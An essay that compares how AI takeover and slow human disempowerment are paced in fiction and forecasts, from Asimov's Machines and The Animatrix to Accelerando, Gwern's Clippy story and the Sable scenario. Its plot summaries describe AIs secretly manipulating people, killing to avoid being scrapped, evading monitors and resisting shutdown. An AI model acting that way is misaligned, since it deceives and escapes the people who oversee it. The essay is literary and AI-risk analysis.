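In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), from the same anthology, every home has a "logic", a terminal that supplies news, phone calls, bookkeeping and answers. One faulty unit, Joe, starts telling anyone who asks how to rob a bank or dispose of a body. A technician explains that nobody can shut the network down, because people have forgotten how to run any other kind of civilization. Leinster covers this slow loss of control in one speech. The narrator then finds Joe, unplugs it and puts it in his cellar, all in an afternoon. People still depend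 on logics afterwards, and the narrator is glad that things are back to normal.

### Beginning after the loss

Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), opens about ten years after a war during which American industry automated its factories to run almost without workers. Vonnegut had worked in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, where he saw a computer-controlled milling machine cut turbine parts that skilled machinists used to make. In the novel, managers and engineers live on one side of a river in the town of Ilium. Nearly everyone else lives on the other side and has a choice between the army and a public works corps. A huge computer called EPICAC calculates how much of everything the country should make. It has no ambitions, and the managers are the ones who gain from the system.

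Because the story starts late, Vonnegut can spend the novel on what displacement feels like once it is ordinary. People have houses, appliances and medical care, but feel useless. He shows the transition through memories. Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium factory, remembers working with two other young engineers to record the movements of a master machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape so that a row of lathes could repeat them without him. Hertz was proud that they had picked him. Displacement continues during the novel, when an engineer invents a device that does his own job and puts himself and everyone else in his job classification out of work.

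These episodes are among the best in the book, but they leave out most of the transition. Readers learn little about which unions objected, what the owners offered them, or which laws Congress passed. The war explains much of the change, because a country short of workers had good reason to automate and few people would have argued. By the time peace came, the machines were running. This believable account of how a society might slide past its point of no return takes up a small part of a long novel.

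The suspense comes instead from Proteus's story. He grows tired of his job, and a secret group called the Ghost Shirt Society makes him the figurehead of a revolt, which breaks out in the last few of the novel's 35 chapters. Crowds in Ilium smash useful machines along with hated ones. Most of the other cities fail to rise, and the authorities surround the town. Before the leaders give themselves up, they find a crowd happily repairing a vending machine for an orange drink that nobody much liked. One of the leaders admits that he never expected to win and only wanted to leave a record that somebody had tried.

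The revolt has the form of a contest, with weapons, sides and a defeat, but its chances were poor from the start. The ending suggests that victory would not have lasted, because the people of Ilium would have rebuilt the machines themselves.

### One witness and large gaps

Marshall Brain published *Manna* on his own website in 2003. Its narrator, Jacob, opens by saying that the robots began their takeover at a fast-food restaurant, a branch of the Burger-G chain in Cary, North Carolina, rather than in a famous laboratory or a car company. The date was 17 May, and a reposted version of the story gives the year as 2010. Manna is a program that replaces the restaurant's manager and gives employees spoken instructions through headsets, one small task at a time.

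Hardly anybody in 2010 would have noticed that date. Jacob can call a software installation a pivotal moment in history only because he knows what followed, and by doing so he gives a diffuse change the starting event it lacks. He explains that nobody sounded an alarm because people expected a robot to look like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, and to them Manna was just a program on a PC.

Brain includes the economics that Williamson left out. In a passage he posted on his blog, Robotic Nation (2006), better staffing and harder-working employees bring Burger-G's savings to $250 million. Its competitors see this and start installing similar software by 2012. They have little choice, because a chain that refused would have higher costs. By about 2014, nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers has Manna or something like it. The software thus spreads from one restaurant to most low-wage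 employers in four years, without anyone intending that result.

Later, robots that can see take over the physical work too. By the fourth chapter, Jacob lives in a welfare dormitory made of terrafoam, a cheap building material. Robots built the block next door in a week. Two women arrive to tell him about the Australia Project, a society where everyone shares in what the robots produce. One explains that in America the robots concentrated wealth in a way that eventually imprisoned millions of people. Jacob can leave because his father bought him a place in the project years before. Much of the rest of the story is a tour of Australia.

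Manna covers decades through a single witness, Jacob, who spends most of the crucial years far from the important events. He was not present when politicians decided to house the unemployed in dormitories, or when they rejected other ways of sharing the money, so he learns the causes from a lecture. The reader also has no reason to doubt the outcome in America, where nobody organises anything like Vonnegut's revolt. Brain relies instead on curiosity about how each system works and, in the second half, about whether Australia is as good as the visitors claim. He also gave the story away online, so he did not have to persuade an editor or film studio that readers would accept a story told this way.

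| | "With Folded Hands" | *Player Piano* | *Manna* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Apparently weeks in Two Rivers, after decades on other planets | Displacement during a war and the ten years after it; no AI seeks control | Four years for low-wage management, decades for the rest; no AI seeks control |
| Contest time | Probably none, though Sledge and Underhill work on a weapon | A day or two of revolt, with little chance | None in America |
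| Telling time for the displacement | About fifteen magazine pages on two days, 600 words on the following weeks | A few memories and episodes | Roughly the first half |
| Technique | Compression into one household | Starting late | One witness, with large jumps |
| What the technique leaves out | Prices, profits and politics | Most of the transition | The political decisions |

### Did an editor ask for a fight?

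Williamson returned to the humanoids within a year. *Astounding* serialised "...And Searching Mind" from March to May 1948, and it became the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949. "With Folded Hands" showed a household yielding to the robots, but in the sequel an engineer and a small group of people with psychic powers organise and fight them openly. According to a familiar account, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, suggested that people forbidden to use their hands might develop the powers of their minds, which would explain the serial's title.

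If Campbell wanted a struggle because his readers did, this would be direct evidence of a market turning slow defeat into a contest. The account is likely, since Campbell was keen on psychic powers and often gave his writers ideas, but confirming it would take his letters or Williamson's testimony about them. Williamson's comments in a 1991 interview, quoted by Galaxy Press, are about the first story. He wrote it just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb on people's minds, because he worried about where well-meant technology might lead.

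Even if confirmed, the account would support only a modest conclusion. Campbell had bought and printed the original story eight months earlier, and it ends in surrender, so he had no rule against hopeless endings. If he did suggest psychic powers for the sequel, he may simply have liked the idea. A sequel in which people gave in to the humanoids again would also have repeated the first story.

The novel adds a fight and several heroes to the novelette's story, but the resistance doesn't win either, and the machines stay in charge. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, a review of the third book in the series, describes an unsuccessful attempt to stop the humanoids ninety years after the first one. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* calls the novel more hopeful than the "chilling dystopian conclusion" of the novelette. Both descriptions fit, because the engineer ends up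 at peace with the humanoids, and readers still disagree about whether he has learned better or they have altered his mind.

### Which stories researchers find missing

In *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, the designer Christopher Noessel (2018) tried to find gaps in AI fiction systematically. At a workshop, he and seven others listed every AI in screen science fiction they could think of, with some help from online lists. He built this into a survey of films and television shows and tagged each with its "takeaways", the lessons about AI that an audience might draw. He also collected manifestos about AI, tagged their "imperatives", what their writers wanted people to do, and matched these against the takeaways.

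According to Noessel's site, Sci-fi Interfaces, 22 of 49 imperatives appeared in the survey and 27 did not. A later poster on the site puts the number missing at 29. Conversely, *Untold AI* (2018) lists 12 takeaways unconnected to anything in the manifestos, and suggests that some may simply be convenient for storytelling.

More than half of what the manifesto writers cared about was therefore missing from the screen. But Noessel compared subjects, and a film can cover job losses at any speed. His list also began with what eight people remembered, which favours famous films, and one person assigned the tags used to identify matches. His study is good evidence that screen fiction and AI policy have different concerns, but it doesn't count slow takeovers.

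For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories were dominant and which were missing, and grouped the answers by theme. The scholars came from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. Several wanted more of what one called "boring stories", about AI becoming part of how civilization runs. One of them gave a reason for the shortage that is unrelated to suspense. Much of this AI is in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor most of their audience spend much time.

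The details of the interviews count against the idea that slow displacement is missing from fiction. When the interviewees described boring stories, they mostly meant small benefits, such as better logistics or help with chores. They listed job loss among the dominant stories, though they mentioned it less often than superintelligence or robots, and a few spoke of human "enfeeblement", in which people become powerless and dependent on AI. Chubb and colleagues also say they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves, and an expert who reads few novels could easily think a common plot was missing.

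A broader survey by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) fits this second reading. It drew on about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their hopes and fears about intelligent machines into four pairs. One pair was the hope for a life of ease and the fear of obsolescence, which is the fate of Underhill and most people in Ilium. Obsolescence is one of the four main fears, so it is hardly absent from these works, though the survey does not show how quickly people become obsolete in each one.

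### The same loss in print and on screen

Slow displacement has a long history in print. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live in underground cells, depend on a machine for everything, and no longer know how to repair it. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers quietly run the world economy. Even in print, though, it is harder to find a story that follows the loss as it happens and has no secret weapon, revolt or refuge. *Manna* comes close for about half its length.

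Blockbuster films seem to depict gradual displacement much less often, although nobody has counted them by pace. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), which took more than $500 million worldwide, is the obvious exception. People have spent 700 years aboard a spaceship whose machines feed, carry and entertain them. Although no machine defeated them, they have become so unused to effort that they can barely stand. Like *Player Piano*, the film starts late in the process and ends with a revolt. The captain gets to his feet and switches off the autopilot, which has been following an old order never to return to Earth.

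The director, Andrew Stanton, covers the seven centuries of decline in a few seconds with a row of portraits in the captain's quarters. Each of the ship's commanders is fatter than the last, and the autopilot is a little closer in the background of each picture. The struggle over the ship's wheel ends the same day it begins but gets far more screen time.

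## I, Robot, The Second Renaissance and Accelerando: fiction written as history

The row of portraits in *WALL-E* works because viewers only need to see the trend. A future history, which is fiction in the form of a chronicle, an archive or a set of linked episodes, uses this kind of summary for most of a book or film. It covers decades or more, usually with few developed characters and a narrator who already knows how things ended. Forecasters have also used the form, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

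Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is the model for later writers. Its narrator, a member of the eighteenth and last human species, lives on Neptune two billion years from now and sends the story back into the mind of a twentieth-century writer. The book runs to roughly 300 pages and averages nearly seven million years a page, but its pace varies greatly. The opening chapters detail the quarrels of European governments and even include a scene with dialogue between an American and a Chinese negotiator about a world government, while later a sentence may cover a million years.

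One episode in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* is an early version of an AI takeover, although the superintelligence is made of living tissue. The Third Men, a later human species, grow a giant brain, house it in a concrete tower and ask it for advice. It gradually comes to direct their affairs and has them make more of its kind. When the Third Men resist, the brains wipe them out, apart from some they keep for experiments. The revolt could fill a whole thriller, but Stapledon covers it and the rise of the brains in a few pages because he still has fourteen human species to describe.

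### Half a century between episodes

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects nine stories that first appeared in magazines over the previous ten years. To join them, Asimov added an interview in which a reporter questions Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, at the end of her career in the 2050s. Her memories run from the 1990s, with a nursemaid robot that cannot speak, to 2052, when four huge computers called the Machines manage the world's economy.

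Most of the stories in *I, Robot* are puzzles about a robot that behaves strangely, and the characters solve them in hours or days. The slower social changes happen between the stories. Calvin mentions in a few lines that trade unions and religious groups opposed robots, and that governments then banned them from almost all work on Earth. Asimov uses this history as a transition between puzzles.

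The last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is also a puzzle. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks Calvin about small errors that the Machines should not be making. The steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months behind schedule, and a food plant in China is laying off workers. Byerley has visited the officials who run the world's four regions, and none of them is worried. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of influential people who oppose the Machines, and wants to ban it.

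Calvin tells Byerley not to bother. Members of the Society have been ignoring the Machines' instructions, but the Machines expect this and allow for it. The Machines make the errors deliberately, each just large enough to make a member of the Society lose an important job. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this rule to humanity, and since they think humanity needs them, they protect themselves first. They keep this secret because people would be unhappy to know it. Calvin concludes that humanity no longer has any say in its future. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because wars and depressions are now avoidable, or "evitable".

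Nobody in the story can say when control passed to the Machines, but it was evidently some time before this conversation. Asimov's one clue to how it happened is that engineers used each artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human could check the result. This process resembles the feedback in Bostrom's account of takeoff, but it seems to take years and alarms hardly anyone. The Society's resistance is hopeless because every act of sabotage shows the Machines whom to demote.

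Asimov tells all this through one conversation and Byerley's account of his four visits, with no fighting and no deadline. The story holds readers' attention because the errors need explaining, and the explanation is that the takeover is already complete. In the economists' model of suspense, the takeover is like the suitcase on the game show, which was full or empty from the start. A slow, peaceful and irreversible transfer of power can therefore be the main subject of a story as long as readers have something to find out.

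Hollywood turned the same idea into an uprising. In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer named VIKI also reasons that protecting humanity means controlling it. It orders household robots to impose a curfew on Chicago, and a detective, a friendly robot and Calvin destroy it that night. The film is an imperfect test of what a studio does to Asimov's plots, because it began as an unrelated murder mystery called *Hardwired* and acquired his title and laws of robotics later. Still, the filmmakers kept the Machines' reasoning and added a coup and a battle that Asimov's story did without.

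### A trade war and a real one

*The Second Renaissance* (2003) is a pair of short animated films in *The Animatrix*, a collection that accompanied the sequels to *The Matrix*. Mahiro Maeda directed them from a story by the Wachowskis. Together the films run for about twenty minutes. They are presented as a file in the archives of Zion, the last human city, with a calm narrator and what looks like news footage.

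The history in *The Second Renaissance* begins when a household robot, B1-66ER, kills its owner because he means to scrap it. A court condemns the robot, people riot for and against robots, and governments start destroying them. The surviving robots found a country called 01, which sells better and cheaper goods than human factories can make. Its credit rating rises while the currencies of human countries collapse. The United Nations responds with a blockade and refuses to admit 01.

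Few films about AI give trade and currencies this much importance, but The Second Renaissance spends only a couple of minutes on them before the war begins. Human governments bomb 01, the machines fight back, and the generals cover the sky with black cloud to cut off the machines' solar power. After winning, the machines send a representative to the United Nations to accept humanity's surrender. It signs the treaty, then detonates a nuclear bomb in the chamber.

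The films give no timetable, but the process seems to take decades, with years of war at the end. The machines' first move for control is hard to identify, because they start by asking for admission and trade, and the humans fire first. The archive shows this, whereas in the original film, *The Matrix*, Morpheus says nobody knows which side struck first.

Maeda makes this rapid summary moving by restaging famous images. A soldier shoots a kneeling robot in the head, as in the photograph of an execution in Saigon in 1968, and another robot stands in front of a tank, as a man did near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Viewers who know the originals bring their feelings about them to characters who are on screen for only a few seconds. The borrowed images also direct attention to acts of violence rather than to events such as a currency losing value, for which there is no comparably famous photograph.

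### A decade in a page

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* appeared as nine stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* before becoming a novel in 2005. It follows Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas for a living, then his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan, over most of the twenty-first century and beyond. Between the family scenes, Stross inserts bulletins on the state of the solar system, most of which begin with "Welcome" and the number of the decade.

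The third chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) begins with a thief in Edinburgh stealing the glasses that hold much of Manfred's memory. Manfred sits on the pavement and tries to remember who he is. This scene lasts perhaps two minutes and takes about 450 words. A bulletin of about 260 words follows. It reports that factories now make most of the planet's thinking power, that the number of microprocessors doubles every fourteen months, and that some politicians are looking for ways to give AIs the vote. The story then returns to the thief, who puts on the glasses and hears them talk.

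Stross fits some of the social history into the family scenes. The thief's mother worked in a call centre until nobody needed humans to answer telephones. She now stacks shelves, and that work is disappearing too. Stross covers these two displacements, which *Manna* would have described at length, in three sentences about a minor character's childhood.

The bulletins also give figures for the change. By the fourth decade, the processors around people have thousands of times the combined power of human brains, and their power doubles every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months, down from fourteen months in the earlier bulletin. In Bostrom's terms, the takeoff is slow or moderate, depending on where one starts counting, and no single AI or company is behind it.

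Humanity loses its place in the sixth chapter, while the main characters are absent. Stross opens the chapter with a paragraph covering eight years, during which Amber's ship orbits a distant star and almost nothing happens. The crew have uploaded copies of their minds into an alien network, and Amber then wakes in a strange bedroom and talks to a ghostly alien. The conversation lasts minutes but takes up several pages. The alien tells her that humans are extinct, and a copy of the family's robot cat, Aineko, later tells her that this is a lie.

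A bulletin in the same chapter reports that back home "the damnfool human species has finally succeeded in making itself obsolete". Companies run by software have become conscious and are outcompeting people. Most AI thrillers would build towards this event, but here it gets a few hundred words. Amber, the heroine, is light-years away and can do nothing about it.

By the eighth chapter, the surviving humans live mostly on Earth or in floating cities on Saturn. A leaflet for new arrivals to Saturn explains that the basics are free, but that the newcomer probably has no skills anyone will pay for. Richer worlds run on a newer economic system, which people can join only if surgery makes their minds less human. The leaflet is funny and gives a clear picture of gradual disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and have legal rights but no influence over what happens in the richer worlds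 nearby. The main contest left to them is an election over whether to flee from the Vile Offspring, their name for the descendants of uploaded minds and AIs.

| | "The Evitable Conflict" | *The Second Renaissance* | *Accelerando* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Undated, but complete by 2052 | Apparently decades, ending in a war | Roughly four or five decades |
| Contest time | None that matters | Probably years of war | None over who rules, only over whether to flee |
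| Telling time for the takeover | The whole story, as one conversation and four remembered visits | Nearly all of about twenty minutes | Mainly short bulletins in a novel of about 400 pages |
| Main devices | Gaps between stories, and a puzzle | An archive and borrowed news images | Bulletins between family scenes |

### Stross's objection to cheerful readings

The LessWrong essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends the novel to people who expect AI to arrive gradually and to remain controlled by many competing parties. It reprints most of the bulletins and as little of the family plot as possible, and the history is still easy to follow. The essay calls the book unrealistically optimistic and warns that Stross was trying to tell a good story that humans could understand, which introduces a separate bias.

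Stross replied in the comments that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than the essay supposed. He explained that the narrator is Aineko, a superintelligence that looks like a cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the people in the last one are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. Posting as cstross on Hacker News in 2026, he said that the whole species is extinct by the end. On his blog, in a passage that Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes, he complained about emails from readers who thought he believed a technological paradise was imminent.

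Stross had already given this account of Aineko in 2013, so he did not invent it in response to the current AI boom. His readers had some excuse, though, because the bulletins announce that death is over and that life has triumphed, and the one before the last chapter's main events describes human colonies as rich and varied. If Aineko is the narrator, these passages are the victor's version of history, but a reader has to work that out. When a cheerful summary reports a loss, many readers will adopt its tone, whereas a scene can show how the loss affects the characters.

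In the novel, advanced minds stay close to their star because communication is fastest there, which leaves the cold space around dim stars free for weaker beings. A commenter on the essay objected that even very impatient minds could trade in claims on distant resources, so somebody would profit from sending machines to collect them. The essay itself argues that a single expanding power would be enough to threaten everyone. If these objections are right, Stross gave the human survivors better prospects than his premises allow, even before Aineko's deception.

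### An economy without a plot

*The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is a forecast about "ems", computer models of individual human brains that behave as the originals would. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson likened the book to science fiction that has no plot or characters but does make sense.

Hanson argues that once ems are cheap, they can do any human job for less than a human would charge, so people lose their jobs. Because factories can make ems as fast as they can build computers, competition pushes an em's wage down to about the cost of running it. Employers mostly want copies of the few hundred most productive people. Hanson estimates that without the limit set by human population growth, the economy could double every month instead of every fifteen years. Twelve doublings in a year would make it about 4,000 times larger.

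A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. In one month it experiences about 83 years, which Hanson rounds to a century, and then it has to retire. He suggests that the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Humans would see a moderate takeover at most, but an em civilization would have a thousand years of history in the same period. A novelist would have to choose which timescale to follow, while Hanson can describe both.

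Hanson covers far more institutions than Stross does, including politics, religion and the layout of cities. He criticises how drama uses the same idea. By his count, about a third of the episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* involve something like an em, but the rest of the world stays familiar. In one, a company sells fans a copy of a singer's mind that chats with them about hair and clothes. Hanson objects that if ems were cheap enough for that, they would be cheap enough for every other job, and the economy would be unrecognisable.

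The episode still gives viewers one copied singer to worry about, which *The Age of Em* does not attempt. Hanson's short-lived copies, which do a few hours' work and then end or retire, are part of an analysis of labour costs. The series has almost certainly reached a much larger audience, although fame, price and the popularity of television would explain a lot of that. All of Hanson's detail depends on ems arriving before other AI has taken over most work. Jim Rutt, the host, admired the book but thought that ordinary software would probably take over first, in which case the institutions Hanson describes will never exist.

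### Turning points and hindsight

Unlike most drama, future histories can spend decades or millions of years on a change without including a contest that people might win. But they still tend to choose the kinds of events a film would. *The Second Renaissance* presents a long economic shift as a trial, a founding, a bombing and a treaty. Stapledon and Asimov also include founders and world leaders. In *Accelerando*, Manfred helps to set the legal precedent for uploaded minds, and Amber builds the first great power around Jupiter. One family is unlikely to be so close to so many decisive events, but without the family Stross would have had only the bulletins to tell the story.

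Historians also select events, and a trial or a treaty may really have changed something. But if a historian is wrong about which events mattered, others can use the records to show it. Nobody can check whether 01 would have gone to war if the court had spared B1-66ER. In fiction the author decides what caused what, and a neat chain of causes is easier to tell than a thousand small causes.

A narrator who knows the ending also makes it look more certain than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this with real history in 1975. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them an outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when it was false and Fischhoff had asked them to ignore it. Readers of a future history are all told the outcome too. They may learn a lot about how control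 could pass to machines, but they get a poor sense of how easily things might have gone differently or when someone could have intervened.

Another reason the form suits a slow catastrophe better than a sudden one is that somebody has to be left to write the history. Calvin lives under the Machines, and Zion keeps an archive. If every person died within an hour, no human could record the catastrophe. Stross avoids this problem by making the narrator an AI, and a writer could do the same for a takeover that lasted seconds.

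Stross also comes closest to leaving out the turning point. One late bulletin gives the date as "singularity plus one gigasecond", or about 32 years after machine intelligence ran out of control. According to the same bulletin, nobody is sure when that happened, or whether it happened at all.

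## Four stories of takeovers too fast for people to contest

Stross's long history skips the moment when people lose control. Other writers have centred stories on that moment while still giving people no useful way to fight back. Fredric Brown did it in a page, Roger Williams in a novel, Gwern Branwen in an online short story, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in three chapters of a non-fiction book. Each found a different way to keep readers interested without a contest.

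### Thirty-seven words in "Answer"

Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954) is about 250 words long. An engineer named Dwar Ev is about to throw a switch that will join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine, and the first half of the story describes the ceremony. After he throws it, a colleague asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

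The passage from the machine's reply to the end is 37 words long. Most people need about ten seconds to read it, and the events would take perhaps five, so Brown tells the takeover a little more slowly than it happens. Even in that time, Dwar Ev tries to resist. His leap lasts about a second and cannot succeed, but without it readers would not learn that the machine means to stay switched on.

Brown's technique is extreme brevity. A longer version would have to explain why joining many calculators produces a god and why nobody on ninety-six billion planets had worried about it beforehand, but Brown finishes before readers can ask. Few writers can do this. In a preface to a reprint of the story, the novelist David Drake calls it remarkably difficult to tell a real story in 300 to 500 words and says he has failed every time he has tried.

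The publisher Jim Baen added an afterword comparing "Answer" with Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), in which people ask a series of computers the same question until the last computer creates a new universe. Baen first thought the two were the same story, then decided they merely had the same plot. That plot takes a few minutes of story time in "Answer" and trillions of years in "The Last Question".

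### An afternoon, then eternity

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and released online in 2002, also has a switch that someone could use. A programmer named Lawrence has built a computer, Prime Intellect, that must obey Asimov's laws of robotics. One afternoon it works out a new theory of physics in less than a minute and discovers that it can move and alter matter at a distance. The narrator calls this "really the moment the world changed", although nobody present knew it.

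Prime Intellect spends three minutes clearing an overdose of morphine from Caroline, a dying 106-year-old woman in a nearby hospital, and about twenty minutes enlarging and checking its own hardware. Soon afterwards it disables every nuclear weapon on Earth. Williams gives many of these times but no total, though the whole takeover probably lasts about an hour.

For some of that hour, Lawrence could go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, which he thinks would still have a good chance of working. He can't bring himself to destroy his life's work, so he goes outside and watches the pigeons. The choice takes a moment, but his thoughts about love, vanity and parenthood fill several hundred words. Two military men find him on a park bench and demand that he turn the machine off. One, who has already complained that it "makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator", aims a gun at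 Lawrence and pulls the trigger, but the gun vanishes without firing. The other orders a nuclear strike with weapons that no longer work.

The takeover lasts about an hour, but its speed does not decide the outcome, because Lawrence has time to act and chooses not to. Williams could have written a thriller about whether Lawrence would reach the basement.

Williams was more interested in what came after the takeover. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* has eight chapters, and only the second describes the building of the machine and its first hours of power. Three of the other chapter titles begin with "After". According to TV Tropes, the machine soon moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody can be harmed, which annoys Caroline. She is immortal, can have anything she wants, and finds that her life has no meaning. In a late chapter she starts a task that will take years, and Williams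 notes that she has plenty of time.

Williams has described the novel as "really a story about people", despite its title and godlike computer. He builds suspense from the aftermath of the takeover, when nobody can overthrow the machine by force but readers can still wonder what people will do with endless time and what will happen when Caroline confronts Lawrence. By the end, the machine's rule seems to be over, but Williams suggests that the characters may still be inside its simulation. On that reading, the takeover became irreversible during that first afternoon.

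In Williams's 1982 outline, people needed about two thousand years to get from the first discovery about the chips to complete control over matter. "Writing in 1994 I compressed things a bit," he says. In the finished novel the same progress takes about three years, and most of it happens on the last afternoon. He doesn't say why he made the change, but he calls the way AI develops in the book unrealistic and "necessary for a number of plot points". The novel is therefore poor evidence of how fast Williams expected AI to advance.

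### A week told on two clocks

In 2022 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story of an AI takeover told under the headings "1 Second", "1 Minute", "1 Hour", "1 Day", "1 Week" and "1 Month". An experiment at a technology company goes much better than its designer intended and produces an AI that comes to think of itself as Clippy, the paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. Within about a week, people can no longer stop it.

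More than half of the story comes under "1 Week", which Gwern divides into days, from one Friday to the next. "1 Month" has only about 130 words. Three more headings follow, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", with nothing under them. These visible ellipses convey humanity's extinction without describing it, by showing that there is no one left to write about.

The headings follow calendar time, but by Monday Clippy is gaining up to 114,000 years of experience an hour. The week therefore feels crowded, with room for plans, research and changes of strategy, and Gwern can tell the story almost entirely from the machine's viewpoint. This is stretch, as in the *Person of Interest* episode in which the Machine simulates its escapes, but this story has no human whom the reader follows from scene to scene and whose life depends on the result.

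People appear mostly in bracketed asides. The researcher who started the experiment goes to a bar, sleeps, wakes in a panic about his settings, and oversleeps. Over the next few days he loses money on a cryptocurrency, hears that a conference has accepted his paper, and argues on social media. The last aside comes on Monday, and he never seems to find out what he has done. Each time his ordinary life interrupts the main story, readers see how little human time has passed.

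The people who might have resisted are too slow. A government laboratory has a much larger AI, designed so that humans can check every step of its work. The AI detects that something is wrong but takes most of a day to report it, and the managers then start a second run to make sure the warning isn't a mistake. A few people understand what is happening by Wednesday, and by Thursday they are trying to shut down large parts of the Internet, but it is too late to help.

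Gwern also had to explain why Clippy hurries. Early on, it calculates that if nobody has noticed it, hiding for years or even decades would give it better odds than a fast takeover. But it can't be sure it is unnoticed, so it decides, "fast it is." The narrator calls this the biggest mistake Clippy would ever make, though an understandable one. So even in a story written to illustrate a fast takeover, the speed depends on a doubtful decision, and a calmer machine might have waited decades.

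Gwern introduces the story as one that may "help stretch your imagination and defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning". The text contains dozens of links to research, but readers don't see them until they reach the end. Gwern hoped that people would first take the technical language for invented jargon, then discover the papers behind it and read the story again. This worked for some readers. Another reader took the references seriously but couldn't see what argument they made together. The linked research can show that a particular technique exists without making the story's whole chain of lucky events likely.

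### Sable, a machine held back

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reveal the ending in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Three of the book's fourteen chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic, largely from Sable's point of view.

An author who believes that a superintelligence would outthink everyone has trouble writing one as a character, because any plan the author invents is one a human could invent. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by making Sable only moderately more capable than people for most of the story. It fully upgrades its own mind only near the end. Until then, readers can understand what it wants, what stands in its way and why it chooses one course over another. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind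 of prediction and planning, and readers disagree about whether Sable meets that definition before the upgrade.

They present the story as one possible route to extinction, and argue elsewhere in the book that the end is much easier to predict than the route. But a story that shows the end must also show a route to it, so many readers judged the argument by how believable they found the events.

Sable's takeover also isn't very fast. The chapters give no dates, but the events appear to last at least months, long enough for AI development elsewhere to stand still for a considerable time. That makes the takeover moderate on Bostrom's scale of durations. People still don't contest it, because they don't know there is anything to contest.

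| | "Answer" | *Prime Intellect* | Gwern's story | The Sable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Seconds | About an hour | About a week | Undated, apparently months or longer |
| Contest time | None; Dwar Ev's leap comes too late | Some minutes, which Lawrence lets pass | None that matters; people start to act after five or six days | None, because people don't know |
| Telling time for the takeover | 37 of about 250 words | Part of one chapter in eight | Nearly the whole story | Most of three chapters in fourteen |
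| Technique | Extreme brevity | Aftermath | Stretched machine time | A machine held back |
| Who makes the main decision | An engineer | The programmer | The AI | The AI |

"Answer" is the only one of the four stories in which the takeover happens too fast for anyone to do anything. In the other three, people fail because they are unwilling to act, slow to understand or completely unaware. A writer could show the same failures in a takeover that lasted thirty years.

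### Is Sable's jump too big?

The blogger Scott Alexander complained in a 2025 review that the Sable story seemed unnecessarily dramatic. A defender of the book answered that he didn't know what else a story with a superintelligence could look like, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had made theirs about as undramatic as possible. A more precise objection came up in the online argument that followed, about the size of the jump in Sable's abilities rather than its speed.

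The two are different. An AI that improved a little every week for a year would be fast and continuous, while one that stayed the same for ten years and then leapt ahead overnight would be slow overall but discontinuous. One critic thought that Sable's jump was larger than the way companies currently work would suggest, and gave several reasons:

- Galvanic's engineers are impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, but it could already prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A gap that large between what a company expects and what it has built would need a sudden leap.
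- The rest of the world looks much as it did before. Slightly weaker systems should already have changed research and the economy, and might have helped with safety.
- Sable's abilities come from a new technique called parallel scaling, which makes the AI better as more processors work on a problem together. In practice a company would probably find a poor version first, tune it and test it on a small scale.
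- Galvanic makes no serious attempt to measure what Sable can do before using it widely.
- No other AI does anything important, even though rival companies ought to have systems of about the same ability.

The critic guessed that Sable's jump was among the largest 15 per cent of those that might happen, and that the jump in the scenario *AI 2027* was among the largest 35 per cent. The critic thought smaller jumps would substantially reduce the overall risk, but did not claim they would make AI safe.

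The defender replied that smooth lines on a graph of AI progress are made up of many separate jumps. Parallel scaling is invented, but it is comparable to chain-of-thought, a real technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When a company has shown that a new method works, it usually at least doubles the computing power behind it, and often adds more. If many companies keep doing this, some increase may eventually produce more ability than their safeguards can handle. The story is also undated, and if Galvanic built Sable ten years from now, the overall pace would be slower than in *AI 2027*.

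A further reply was that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to ask whether an AI could win even if people didn't hand it power. If governments and companies willingly hand over power because they are racing one another, the AI has little left to do. A story without that handover needs more obstacles, which make it more dramatic.

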